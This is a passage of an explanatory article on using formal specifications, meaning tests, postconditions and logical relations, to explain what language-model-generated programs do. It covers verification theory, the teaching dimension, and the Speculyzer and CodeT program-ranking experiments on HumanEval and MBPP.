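# Formal specifications as explanations of what generated code does

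## What a program specification is and what it can explain

A program specification is a statement of what a program should do, in a form that a machine can check. For example, "the output list is in ascending order" becomes a specification when somebody writes it in logic or in a programming language. Programmers use specifications to test code and, less often, to prove that it has no errors of a certain kind. Specifications have another use now that language models write programs from requests in ordinary language. The person who asked for a program can read a specification to learn what the program does without studying the code.

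This subject belongs to program synthesis, which the survey *Program Synthesis*, by Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, defines as the task of automatically finding a program that satisfies the user's intent, expressed in some form of specification. Intent means what the user wants the program to do, whether or not the request says so. Over the decades, the three main kinds of input to synthesis systems have been logic, examples and natural language.

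Early work on program synthesis used specifications written in logic. *Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1979) describes DEDALUS, a system that used more than a hundred rules to rewrite a logical specification step by step into a program. *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (1978), by the same researchers, specifies the whole-number square root of an integer n ≥ 0 as an integer z with z² ≤ n < (z + 1)². For n = 10 the answer is 3, since 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The formula gives no method for finding z. The paper proposes proving constructively that every permitted input has an output satisfying the condition. Such a proof shows how to find the output, so a program can be extracted from it.

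Few people can write such formulas. Programming by example requires less of the user, who supplies a few inputs and the outputs they should give. The system then searches for a program that reproduces those outputs, although many different programs usually fit the same examples. With a language model, the user only has to write a sentence. But no machine can check a program against an English sentence, so Li, Key and Ellis (2022), in *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis*, had the model write both specifications and programs from the same request. The person therefore receives a specification from the machine instead of supplying one, as Manna and Waldinger had required.

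### Examples and logical relations

Li and colleagues work with two kinds of specification: input-output examples and logical relations. An input-output example pairs one input with the output it should give. For a function that subtracts one list from another element by element, the inputs [2, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 1] should give [1, 2, 0]. Written as executable code, such an example is a test. A logical relation is a condition that must hold between every permitted input and its output. For the same function, it could require that the output be as long as each input and that every element of the output equal the difference of the two elements in that position. Li and colleagues wanted both kinds because language models are bad at predicting the exact output of an unfamiliar program but can often state reasonable constraints on it.

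The term "logical relations" here is unrelated to the technique of the same name in programming-language theory, which is used to prove that two formal accounts of a language's meaning agree.

A logical relation often has two parts. *VERINA* (2025), a collection of 189 programming problems for testing models, defines a precondition as the properties that the inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition as the desired relationship between inputs and outputs. In the square-root example, the precondition is that n is an integer and at least zero, and the double inequality is part of the postcondition. The two together are often called a contract, which doesn't specify what the program should do with an input that violates the precondition, such as −4.

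This is a narrow use of the word "specification", and not everyone in the field shares it. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a September 2025 Dagstuhl seminar where some participants reserved the word for descriptions of expected behaviour, while others would have applied it to nearly any software artefact, including code. The participants gave up on defining "specification" and instead discussed properties of specifications, such as whether they are formal or readable.

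### Two readings of one request

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of an ambiguous request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this can mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. According to Lahiri, a typical model answers with a single line of Python, `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`. The line makes the numbers into the keys of a dictionary, which holds each key only once, and turns the keys back into a list. This is correct only under the first reading.

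Each reading has its own input-output example:

```
remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 2, 3, 4]   # keep one copy
remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 3, 4]      # drop repeated numbers
```

The request goes back to HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems, where the second reading is the intended one. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, had the language model GPT-4 write postconditions for it as Python assertions, that is, lines that stop the program with an error if a condition is false. With `numbers` for the input and `result` for the output, it produced one for each reading:

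```
assert len(set(numbers)) == len(set(result))        # keep one copy
assert all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in result)   # drop repeated numbers
```

The first specification requires the output to contain as many distinct numbers as the input. The second requires every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input. Each rules out the answer expected under the other reading, so a user who sees both can pick the one that matches what they meant. However, each also accepts outputs that are wrong under its own reading. The first accepts the original list with nothing removed, and the second accepts an empty list, because a condition on every member of a list is automatically true when the list has no members.

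Lahiri pairs the second assertion with another:

```
assert all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)
```

Every number that occurs once in the input must now appear in the output, so the empty list fails. The two conditions still accept [4, 3, 1], and they also accept [1, 1, 3, 4], which repeats 1 even though the function is supposed to remove duplicates. A user who cares about order or repeats in the output needs a further condition.

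### Ways to check a program

A specification describes what a program should do, and checking whether the program does it is a separate task. Lahiri distinguishes three ways to check.

Testing runs the program on a finite number of inputs, so passing tests guarantee only that the program behaved as specified on those inputs.

A run-time check leaves the assertion in the program, so the computer evaluates it every time the program runs in actual use. It covers every input the program receives, including those no tester thought of. But it slows the program down and detects an error only when the error happens.

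A proof covers all permitted inputs at once. The tools that attempt such proofs are called verifiers, and they fall into two broad families. In tools such as Dafny and Verus, the programmer annotates the code and an automatic solver tries to prove the resulting logical claims. In tools such as Lean and Rocq, the user builds the proof step by step. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. One of its examples is a small program that decides whether a number is not prime by trying divisors up to the square root. The verifier broke the claim that this program meets its specification into 15 smaller theorems and proved 14 of them automatically. The remaining theorem, which needed an interactive proof, was the one that justifies stopping at the square root. It states that a number is prime exactly when nothing between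 2 and its square root divides it.

Proof also has limits. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition under which a program satisfies its contract if the output meets the postcondition whenever the input meets the precondition *and the program finishes*. Under that definition alone, a program that runs forever satisfies any contract. A verifier's failure to find a proof also doesn't show that the program is wrong, because there may be a proof that the tool can't find.

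No general procedure can decide, for every program and every logical relation, whether the relation holds on all inputs. Li and colleagues therefore test each relation on a few inputs suggested by the language model. Some relations will pass these tests but be false on other inputs, so they always show the user which inputs they tested. Input-output examples don't have this problem, because running the program once shows whether an example is correct.

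### From tests to domain-specific languages

Lahiri orders specifications from partial to complete. Tests are the most partial. Code contracts are next, and consist of assertions, preconditions and postconditions written in the programming language itself, like the Python lines above. Tests and code contracts both work in any mainstream language, and a computer checks them by running the program. Logical contracts are third, and are written in languages such as Dafny, F* and Verus. They can use "for all" and "there exists" to make claims about infinitely many values, and checking them requires a verifier. Domain-specific languages are the most complete. Each is a notation made for one kind of task, and a specification written in it is complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from it. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, which has produced verified parsers (programs that read structured data)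 for 20 standard network formats, starting from the prose of the published standards.

He presents the range as a choice of how much effort to put into reliability. For someone who wants an explanation, the effort is in reading. A test is easy to understand but covers only one input, while a specification complete enough to generate the code covers everything but may take as much study as the code would have.

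### Correct and complete specifications

A specification can fail to match the user's intent by being too strong or too weak. It is correct if every intended output satisfies it, and too strong if it rejects an intended output or excludes an input the user wants to allow. It is complete if every unintended output violates it, and too weak if it accepts an unintended output. For a user who wants [1, 3, 4], the example ending in [1, 2, 3, 4] is too strong because it rejects the right answer. The assertion that also accepts an empty list is correct but too weak.

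Preconditions can also be wrong. *VERINA* has a function that takes a list s and a position k, counted from zero, with the precondition that k be less than the length of s. A generated precondition that requires k to be less than the length minus one looks almost the same, but it excludes the last element. A verifier would not detect this, because it checks the code only for inputs the precondition permits.

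The weakest specification is a vacuous one, which every program satisfies. The postcondition "true" is an example. Wang and colleagues point out that a contract is also vacuous if no input can meet its precondition, because no program can break it.

Papers use different names for these properties, which can reverse the meaning of a result. Endres and colleagues use "correct" and "complete" as above, and so does *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for generated postconditions. Lahiri calls the first property "soundness" and the second "completeness". *SpecRL* (2026) follows the same pattern but measures both properties against the program's actual behaviour, not against what the user wanted. *VERINA* and *VerusEval* swap Lahiri's terms, calling a specification "sound" if it accepts nothing wrong and "complete" if it accepts everything right.

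"Sound" has two meanings for specifications, each suited to a different use. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) treats a violation as an alarm, so it calls a specification sound if every violation points to a real bug. When acceptance is instead treated as a certificate of correctness, a specification is sound if it never accepts a wrong program. The postcondition "true" is perfectly sound in the first sense and about as unsound as possible in the second, because it accepts every program and so never raises a false alarm.

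All these definitions compare a specification with an intent that exists only in the user's head. A computer can't run that intent, so experimenters usually replace it with a reference solution, a program they assume is correct. Endres and colleagues, for instance, count a postcondition as correct if the reference solution satisfies it on every test input. This result can be wrong if the reference solution has a bug or the tests miss important inputs.

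### What kind of explanation this is

A specification explains *what* a program does, but not how. The ordering condition for a sorted list is the same whether the program sorts quickly or slowly, and the Python assertions above hold both for a program that uses a dictionary and for one that compares every pair of numbers. A specification also usually omits side effects, which are things a program does besides producing its output, such as changing stored data. Manna and Waldinger limited their deductive method to programs without side effects, and a relation between input and output doesn't cover file deletion unless somebody writes that in.

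A specification also does not explain *why* the model wrote this program and not another. Lahiri attributes a model's choice between the two readings of "remove duplicates" to statistical pattern-matching against its training data. The assertion describing the resulting program contains no information about that process, and may even come from a separate query to the model, as in the work of Li and colleagues.

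A specification can explain a program only if it is true of the program, it is informative, and the reader understands it. Li and colleagues base their method on these requirements.

A specification is true here if it describes what the program actually does, including its mistakes. Suppose the user wanted [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] to give [1, 3, 4], but the model supplied the dictionary version, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. A correct specification of the user's intent would be false of this program and would not explain it. Stating the actual output is useful because the user can see at once that it is not what they asked for. Li and colleagues argue more generally that a good explanation of an incorrect program should be wrong as a description of the intended program.

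A specification can be true but uninformative. Li and colleagues give the example of a specification that the program's output equals itself. Less absurd statements can have the same problem. "Every number in the result comes from the input" is true of both the dictionary version and the program the user wanted. A user who read only this would have no reason to suspect a mistake, and might well be reassured.

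Some readers understand a statement about a program more easily than others, and statements that cover more cases tend to be harder to understand. One of the problems that Feng and colleagues use asks whether a list could be a sorted list that someone has rotated by moving some elements from the front to the back. Their formal specification defines a "drop" as a place where an element is larger than the next one, counting the first element as the one after the last. The answer is yes exactly when the list has at most one drop. This covers every list, but the reader has to work out why it matches the request, whereas it is easy to see that [4, 1, 2, 3] should give "yes". Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that users read the examples their system has accepted instead of the formal definitions, but those examples cover only about ten lists.

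## How much examples and relations can say about a program

One can treat a specification as the set of programs that satisfy it. Programs that give the same output for every input count as one program, since no statement about inputs and outputs can distinguish them. Adding a condition to a specification either removes programs from the set or leaves it unchanged. A vacuous specification allows every program, and a contradictory one allows none. One specification is stronger than another if it allows only some of the programs that the other allows.

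These sets are usually infinite, but the set of Boolean functions of two inputs is small enough to count. Such a function receives two values, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. It has four possible input pairs and can return either value for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. The input-output example f(0,0) = 1 fixes one of the four outputs and leaves 8 functions.

Suppose the reader learns instead that the function is monotone, which means that changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. (This relation is slightly more general than the earlier ones, because it compares the outputs for different inputs.) Six functions satisfy it:

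| Function | f(0,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,0) | f(1,1) | Examples needed to identify it among these six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x and y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x or y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a reader already knows that the function is monotone, the example f(0,0) = 1 leaves only the function that always returns 1, while f(0,0) = 0 leaves the other five monotone functions. The first example therefore tells that reader much more. Without the monotonicity relation, the two examples are equally informative, since each leaves 8 of the 16 possible functions.

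### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, studied how many examples it takes to identify a function when the learner knows which class of functions it comes from. A teaching sequence for a function is a list of examples that fits that function and no other function in the class. The teaching dimension of a class C is the length needed for the function that is hardest to teach:

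TD(C) = the maximum, over all functions f in C, of the length of the shortest teaching sequence for f

The last column of the table gives these shortest lengths for the monotone functions, so the teaching dimension of that class is 3.

The number of examples needed to identify a function depends as much on the class of functions the reader considers possible as on the function itself. To identify "x and y", a reader who thinks any of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs is possible needs all four outputs, because a missing output could be either 0 or 1. A reader who knows that the function is monotone needs only f(1,1) = 1, f(0,1) = 0 and f(1,0) = 0. If the reader also knows that the function returns 1 exactly when every input in some fixed set is 1, the two examples with output 0 are enough.

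The difference grows with more inputs. Suppose an alarm has ten switches and sounds when switches 2, 5 and 7 are all on. A reader who knows that the alarm only requires certain switches to be on can identify them from four examples. In the first, only switches 2, 5 and 7 are on and the alarm sounds, so no other switch is necessary. In each of the other three, one of those switches is turned off and the alarm stays silent. Goldman and Kearns prove that the number of examples needed for rules of this kind is the smaller of r + 1 and n, where r is the number of switches that matter and n is the total number. A reader who assumes nothing about the alarm would need all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

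A single possible exception can require just as many examples. Suppose the reader knows that the alarm either always sounds or fails for exactly one combination of switches. If it fails, one example is enough to show where, but if it always sounds, the reader needs all 1,024 examples to be sure, since each rules out only one possible exception. Goldman and Kearns use a class of this form to show that the teaching dimension can be as large as the number of functions in the class minus one. They also prove that in every such extreme case, removing one function from the class (here, the alarm that always sounds) brings the teaching dimension down to 1.

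"The alarm always sounds" is also a short relation that covers all 1,024 cases. This is the main advantage of relations over examples, although the reader has to check that the relation holds or trust somebody who has checked it.

*On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024) calls the teaching dimension the classical model in machine teaching, a field applied in education and explainable AI. The teaching dimension is defined for a known class of functions, but nobody can list all the programs that a reader of generated code might have in mind. One can instead treat the candidate programs sampled from a model as the class and prefer specifications that few of them satisfy. Even in a known class, finding the shortest list of examples is hard. Goldman and Kearns show that it is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem, which has no known exact method that is fast in all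 cases. Repeatedly picking the example that rules out the most remaining functions gives a list within a logarithmic factor of the shortest.

### Completing the "remove duplicates" relation

A relation can leave out much of what a program does, and filling the gaps makes the relation longer. This happens, for example, with a request to remove every number that appears more than once in a list, where the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should give [1, 3, 4].

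| Condition added | Outputs still accepted for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] |
|---|---|
| Every returned number occurs once in the input | Any list made of 1s, 3s and 4s, including the empty list |
| Every number that occurs once in the input is returned | Any such list with at least one 1, one 3 and one 4, including [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4] |
| No returned number is repeated | The six orderings of 1, 3 and 4 |
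| The returned numbers keep their order from the input | [1, 3, 4] |

The first two conditions are the assertions from the previous section. In Python, the other two are:

```
assert len(result) == len(set(result))
assert result == sorted(result, key=numbers.index)
```

Now only the intended output passes, for this input and every other. But the user has four assertions to read, and a single line can replace them all:

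```
assert result == [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

The part after the `==` is a program for the task. It could be the body of the function the user asked for if it had `return` in front of it, so anyone who can read this assertion could have read the code instead.

The complete relation can still be useful if the actual program is more complicated. The line above searches the whole list once for every number in it, which takes about 100 million comparisons for a list of 10,000 numbers. A faster program would first count how often each number occurs, in one pass. That program would be longer, and the slow line would be a reasonable summary of it.

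Some programs have a complete specification that is much shorter than any practical way of computing the answer. For example, the square-root condition from the previous section is complete because it allows exactly one output for each n. Most functions have no such short specification, as a counting argument shows. There are 2³² Boolean functions of five inputs, and listing the outputs of one of them takes 32 bits. Fewer than 2³¹ descriptions have 30 bits or less, so more than half of the functions can't have a complete description that short in any notation. Programs are descriptions too, so the same limit applies to them. The strongest true statement about a program can therefore be as long as the program itself, in which case a shorter explanation has to leave something out.

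Endres and colleagues faced this problem when looking for a way to score postconditions. Ideally, they would compare each one with the strongest postcondition of a reference solution, but they call computing it intractable and instead count how many wrong programs each postcondition rejects.

Trying to specify all of a program's behaviour can also introduce errors. In one task, the program must replace each run of more than two spaces in a text with a hyphen and every other space with an underscore. When asked for a postcondition without further guidance, GPT-4 tried to cover the whole task and, among other things, prohibited two underscores in a row, although two consecutive spaces should become two underscores. When the prompt asked for only one aspect of the behaviour, GPT-4 wrote that the result contains no spaces, which is correct but allows many wrong results.

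### When leaving things out is right

Sometimes several outputs are acceptable, and a specification that allows only one of them is too strong. If a user asks for the elements that two lists share, in any order, a program given [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] can return either [2, 3] or [3, 2].

Lahiri discusses a GPT-4 specification for this task that requires every returned element to be in both inputs and prohibits repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it. The corrected version requires an element to be in the result exactly when it is in both inputs. It still leaves the order open, which is harmless. Lahiri's measure of completeness also allows for such freedom. It is the fraction of changed known outputs that a specification rejects, and a specification need not reject them all because some may be acceptable.

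The computer scientist Peter Ladkin makes the same point about larger systems in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), using a system for banking transactions as an example. Nobody can predict which customers will arrive, in what order, or how much money they will move, so the specification has to permit many sequences of events. Ladkin calls a specification that permits only one sequence "highly undesirable".

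Leaving order unspecified creates a difficulty for an explanation that it doesn't create for a requirement. A program that returns shared elements always returns them in some order, and a statement about that order would be true and informative. Whether to include it depends on what the reader will do with the result. A reader who passes the list to another program that expects sorted data needs to know the order, but most other readers don't. A reader who sees no condition on order also can't tell whether order doesn't matter or somebody forgot to specify it.

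### Why no tool can check every relation

No general procedure can check every program against every relation. This limit goes back to 1936, when Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to properties of the function a program computes. No procedure can decide for every program whether its function has a given property, unless every program's function has it or none does.

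No tool can check, for every program, the "remove duplicates" condition that each returned number occurs exactly once in the input. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P and then returns the list [2], whatever Q's input. If P stops, Q violates the condition on the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], because 2 occurs there twice. If P runs forever, Q never returns anything, so it never violates the condition. A tool that could check the condition for every program could therefore be used to determine whether any given P stops, which Turing proved impossible. The argument also works for specifications that require the program to finish, if Q instead runs P and then returns the correct answer, because Q then meets the specification exactly when P stops.

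The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. For the Boolean functions above, four runs are enough to answer any question about inputs and outputs. For programs with infinitely many possible inputs, verifiers rely on help from whoever wrote the code and sometimes stop without an answer.

Often that help is a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. For example, a program may go through the input list and add each number that occurs once in the whole list to the result. Its invariant is that after k steps, the result contains exactly those of the first k numbers that occur once in the whole list, in their original order. This is true at the start, when k is 0 and the result is empty, and each step keeps it true. At the end, when k is the length of the list, the invariant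 is the complete relation from above, so these three checks cover lists of every length.

McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces this method to Turing and John von Neumann, who wrote proofs about small programs before Robert Floyd put the method in general form in 1967. McCarthy had also published early work on proving programs correct. In his account, the user debugs a proof that a computer can check. A finished proof can be checked mechanically even if it wasn't found that way.

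Testing a relation on sampled inputs is easier, and a single failure shows that the relation is false, but a false relation can pass every test. Suppose the claim is that the output of the "remove duplicates" program is always as long as the number of distinct values in the input. This is true for every list without repeats but false for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], which has four distinct values but gives three numbers. If a tester draws lists of five random numbers between 0 and 999, only about 1% of them contain a repeat, so the chance that 100 such lists all pass is about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In general, a relation that fails on a fraction p of the inputs passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testing every list of up to three numbers from a small range would reveal this mistake, so the choice of inputs can matter more than their number.

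### What a proof leaves open

A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches what somebody wanted, because intent is informal and a proof can only relate formal statements. Programmers knew about this problem long before language models. One contributor to *Letter to the Editor* (1979), with ten years' experience of statistical and econometric software, divided software errors mainly into mistakes in the program and mistakes in the specification, and couldn't recall any case where a correctness proof would have been useful.

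The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection, about the machine that runs the program. In *Program verification* (1988) he argued that deduction can verify algorithms, because they are logical structures, but not programs, which he regarded as causal models of those structures. A computer is a physical system whose behaviour people can know only from experience. He concluded that verification can't guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. *Deductive program verification (a practitioner's commentary)* (1992) agrees with him, arguing that correctness proofs for algorithms rest on assumptions that don't hold in real computers. One such assumption could be that numbers can grow without limit.

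Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) replied in *Editorial Process Verification* that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee of what happens on the hardware. Fetzer answered in the same issue that his target was the view of Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of running it. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless. He objected to pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

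The logician Jon Barwise accepted the gap between a proof and the real machine but doubted that it was special to computers. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) describes verification as applied mathematics. The proof is about a mathematical model of the computer, and its conclusion holds for the real machine insofar as the model fits. Barwise called confusing the model with the machine the "Fallacy of Identification". Engineers usually can't prove that a model fits, but they have the same kind of evidence for it as in any other use of mathematics, and Barwise thought the models of computers were better than average.

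His reply concedes that the result is conditional. That is most of what Fetzer needed against Hoare, but it doesn't support abandoning proofs. Ladkin's *Limiting Program Verification* later suggested writing the condition into the requirement, by replacing a requirement P with "either the hardware has failed or P". If the program meets this new requirement and P turns out false, the hardware has failed, so the owner should call a hardware engineer rather than the programmers.

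Ladkin also offered a much shorter refutation of Fetzer's claim that verification is impossible. In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) points out that if the specification is equivalent to "true", one step of logic proves that the program meets it. This refutes the literal claim, but the specification is vacuous, so it can't be used to predict what the machine will do.

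### Smith on specifications and the world

An argument by the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith bears more directly on intent. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), he argued that a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. He wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and stop using the word "correctness". If the two disagree, there is no reason to trust the specification more, because specifications are also complicated and have bugs.

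Smith's example is a program that splits a number C into two factors. The specification requires numbers A and B with A × B = C. For 14, the programmer expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14, just as it returns 1 and C for every other number. The program still has a valid proof that it meets the specification. The programmer then adds that neither A nor B may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Both specifications were too weak, which a proof that the program meets them cannot show.

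Smith also argued that both descriptions depend on a simplified model of the world, which may omit something important. On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack after the moon rose and reflected its radar signals. Smith argued that a proof of the software would probably not have prevented this, because a specification written by the same designers would have omitted the moon as well.

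Contracts for ordinary objects have the same problem. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use no more than 200 watts and have a volume of half a cubic metre. The contract is too weak, because a cold plastic bag could satisfy it, as could a refrigerator that throws things at whoever opens the door. It is also too strong, because a good refrigerator breaks it when somebody unplugs it or puts a running toaster inside. People reading the contract fill these gaps with common sense, but a verifier can use only the assumptions that somebody has written down.

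In a 1996 reply to Smith, Ladkin agreed that requirements are the weak point but denied that every specification rests on a simplified model. He argued that leaving out details need not distort anything, since "my jacket is red" is true whether or not the speaker mentions its size. He also argued that if people had access to the world only through models, they could never tell whether a model resembled it. Ladkin thinks people can establish with certainty that purely mathematical requirements, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, are right.

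Ladkin's example works because mathematicians already agree on what "greatest common divisor" means. "Remove duplicates" is also purely about lists of numbers, so it doesn't depend on a model of the world either. But it has two readings, and a program can be proved correct for the one the user didn't mean. Ladkin's reply therefore limits Smith's argument about models of the world but leaves his argument about factoring intact.

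McCarthy separated the two problems with terms from the philosophy of language, using the example of a program that directs aircraft landings. Its "illocutionary" specification relates the messages it receives to the instructions it sends. For instance, it must clear a plane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a mathematical question. Its "perlocutionary" specification is that the planes land safely, which also depends on sensors, radio links and pilots who obey. Given a theory of how the sensors, links and pilots behave, one can try to prove that meeting the first specification ensures the second.

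He also listed what can still go wrong after a successful proof. The machine may fail, the manual may describe it incorrectly, the compiler or the verifier may have bugs, and the formal specification may not describe what the customer wanted. McCarthy recommended guarding against this last error with redundant specifications, which state the same intent in more than one way. In the "remove duplicates" case, the example ending in [1, 3, 4] contradicts the assertion that the output has as many distinct numbers as the input. At least one must be wrong, and the user can find this out before anybody writes the program. However, if both came from the same misreading of the request, they would not contradict each other.

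## The Speculyzer experiments on specifications as explanations

McCarthy's advice to state the same intent in more than one way is easy to follow when a language model writes the statements. Speculyzer, short for "Specification Synthesizer", samples 100 programs and 100 specifications for a single request and runs every program against every specification. The results help it choose the program most likely to be right, and then a specification that explains this program to the user. *I Speak, You Verify* (Key, Li and Ellis, 2022) described the first version. The same researchers revised the paper in 2023 as *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis*, and Li and colleagues presented it at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

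The programs and specifications came from Codex, a family of OpenAI models that much stronger ones have since replaced. The accuracy figures are therefore out of date, but the rule for choosing an explanation works with any model that can write both programs and specifications.

### Sampling programs and specifications

Speculyzer uses a different prompt for each kind of output. To get a program, it gives the model the first line of a Python function, with the request as a comment. To get a test, it adds an empty function body, a comment such as "Check if sub_list works", and the beginning of an `assert` statement, which the model completes with an input and an expected output. The prompt for a logical relation starts with two worked examples for the smaller Codex model and five for the larger one.

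In one of these worked examples, a function repeats every vowel in a text, so that "abcdefg" becomes "aabcdeefg". The relation requires the output to contain twice as many vowels as the input. It is a short Python function, followed by calls that run it on inputs such as "sounds good to me".

The vowel example also shows why the researchers wanted relations as well as tests. To write a test for "sounds good to me", the model must produce "soouunds gooood too mee", and one wrong letter makes the test wrong. The relation doesn't require the model to work out the output, but it accepts a program that wrongly turns "abcdefg" into "abcdefgae", because that output also has four vowels. Other relations in the prompt are complete, such as the one that requires the k-th largest number in a list to equal `sorted(nums)[-k]`.

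Later measurements support the worry about exact outputs. *DeCon* (2025) collected assertions that four language models wrote for HumanEval problems and found that 54.1% of the distinct assertions were wrong and another 8.3% did not compile. *DeCon* uses generated postconditions to detect the wrong assertions, which resembles the reasoning behind Speculyzer.

When Key and colleagues used tests and relations separately to choose a program, both helped, but tests helped more. One likely reason is that many wrong programs satisfy a weak relation, whereas a wrong test often does little harm because no candidate produces the output it specifies.

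The model writes the specifications without seeing the programs, so a mistake in one program can't carry over into the tests, but a misreading of the request can still affect both.

### Choosing a program

After running everything, the system knows which programs pass which specifications. It calculates the share of tests that each program passes, the share of relations it passes, and the size of its cluster, which is the share of candidates that behave in the same way on the specifications. The revised version also uses the normalised log probability of the program, a measure of how likely the model was to write that text. Logistic regression combines these numbers into an estimate of the probability that the program is correct:

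```
score       = w0 + w1 × (tests passed) + w2 × (relations passed) + w3 × (cluster size) + ...
probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))
```

The researchers fitted the weights w on problems whose known tests show which candidates are right. If no candidate for a new request reaches a chosen probability, the system gives no answer, because the researchers thought it better to leave the problem to a human programmer than to risk introducing a subtle bug.

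Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, independently developed a simpler method that uses only tests and has no weights to fit. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying the number of tests passed by the number of programs. In their experiments, they used the square root of the number of programs because they considered the number of tests passed more important.

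One of their problems is to check whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold t. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 of the generated tests. Another group of 30 programs wrongly accepted numbers equal to t but passed 226 tests. The correct group still scored higher, with √61 × 218 ≈ 1,703 against √30 × 226 ≈ 1,238.

This works only if wrong programs make different mistakes, and an ambiguous request can lead them to make the same one. Another problem is to sort a list in ascending order if "sum(first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order if it is even. The sum is meant to include only the first and last numbers. Four programs added up the whole list and passed 138 tests, while three correct programs passed 158. The wrong group scored higher, 276 to 274.

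With a smaller Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, the model had written a correct program but CodeT ranked a wrong group first. They attributed about a fifth of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, overlooked corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the request.

### Accuracy and calibration

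The usual measure of accuracy is pass@1, the percentage of problems for which the top-ranked program passes the benchmark's own tests. The revised Speculyzer reached 85.7% on HumanEval and 70.5% on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems written by crowd workers. In the first version, the figures were 78.05% and 67.13%.

The size of Speculyzer's improvement over CodeT depends on which CodeT result it is compared with. HumanEval requests often include a few input-output examples, which a model can copy when it writes tests. Chen and colleagues removed these examples for their main CodeT result of 65.8%. Key and colleagues left them in for Speculyzer but originally compared it with that result. They acknowledged that direct comparison was difficult and also ran CodeT with their own settings. CodeT reached 74.8% with the examples left in, which is a fairer comparison.

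The weights matter as well. The researchers used cross-validation, so they never scored a problem with weights fitted on that problem, but the weights did come from other problems in the same benchmark. They also tried weights from the other benchmark:

| Method | Pass@1 on HumanEval | Pass@1 on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT, with examples left in the HumanEval requests | 74.8% | 67.7% |
| Speculyzer, weights from the same benchmark | 85.7% | 70.5% |
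| Speculyzer, weights from the other benchmark | 76% | 68% |

Nearly all of the advantage over CodeT disappears when the weights come from the other benchmark. The revised paper still describes the results as similar across datasets. That description fit the first version better, where the same change lowered the HumanEval figure only from 78% to 76%.

Li and colleagues also report that the estimated probabilities are well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the programs with an estimated probability of 80% are correct. A user can then decide how much risk to accept by setting the threshold, which trades precision against recall. Precision is the share of answers that are correct, and recall is the share of solvable problems that the system answers correctly. A problem counts as solvable if at least one of the sampled programs is correct.

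On HumanEval, the revised system had a threshold at which it gave no wrong answers (100% precision) and still solved 44.4% of the problems it could have solved (recall). The first version's recall at 100% precision was 33%.

This doesn't establish that the system makes no mistakes above that threshold. HumanEval has 164 problems, so 44.4% recall means at most 73 correct answers. A system that is wrong 4% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 73 answers in a row right. The threshold also came from trying different values on these same problems, which makes the result look better than it would on new ones.

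### The idea of rational communication

Once Speculyzer has chosen a program, many specifications may be true of it, and the user won't want to read them all. The rule for choosing one comes from *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020), which treats programming by example as a conversation. The user, as speaker, gives examples to convey a program, and the synthesizer, as listener, has to infer which program the user means.

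They explain the idea with a small game. In a row of four cells, one unbroken segment of one or more cells is occupied, which gives ten possible segments. A speaker reveals that cells 2 and 3 are occupied. Four segments fit: 2–3, 1–3, 2–4 and 1–4. Most people would guess 2–3, because a speaker who meant a longer segment would probably have mentioned one of its ends.

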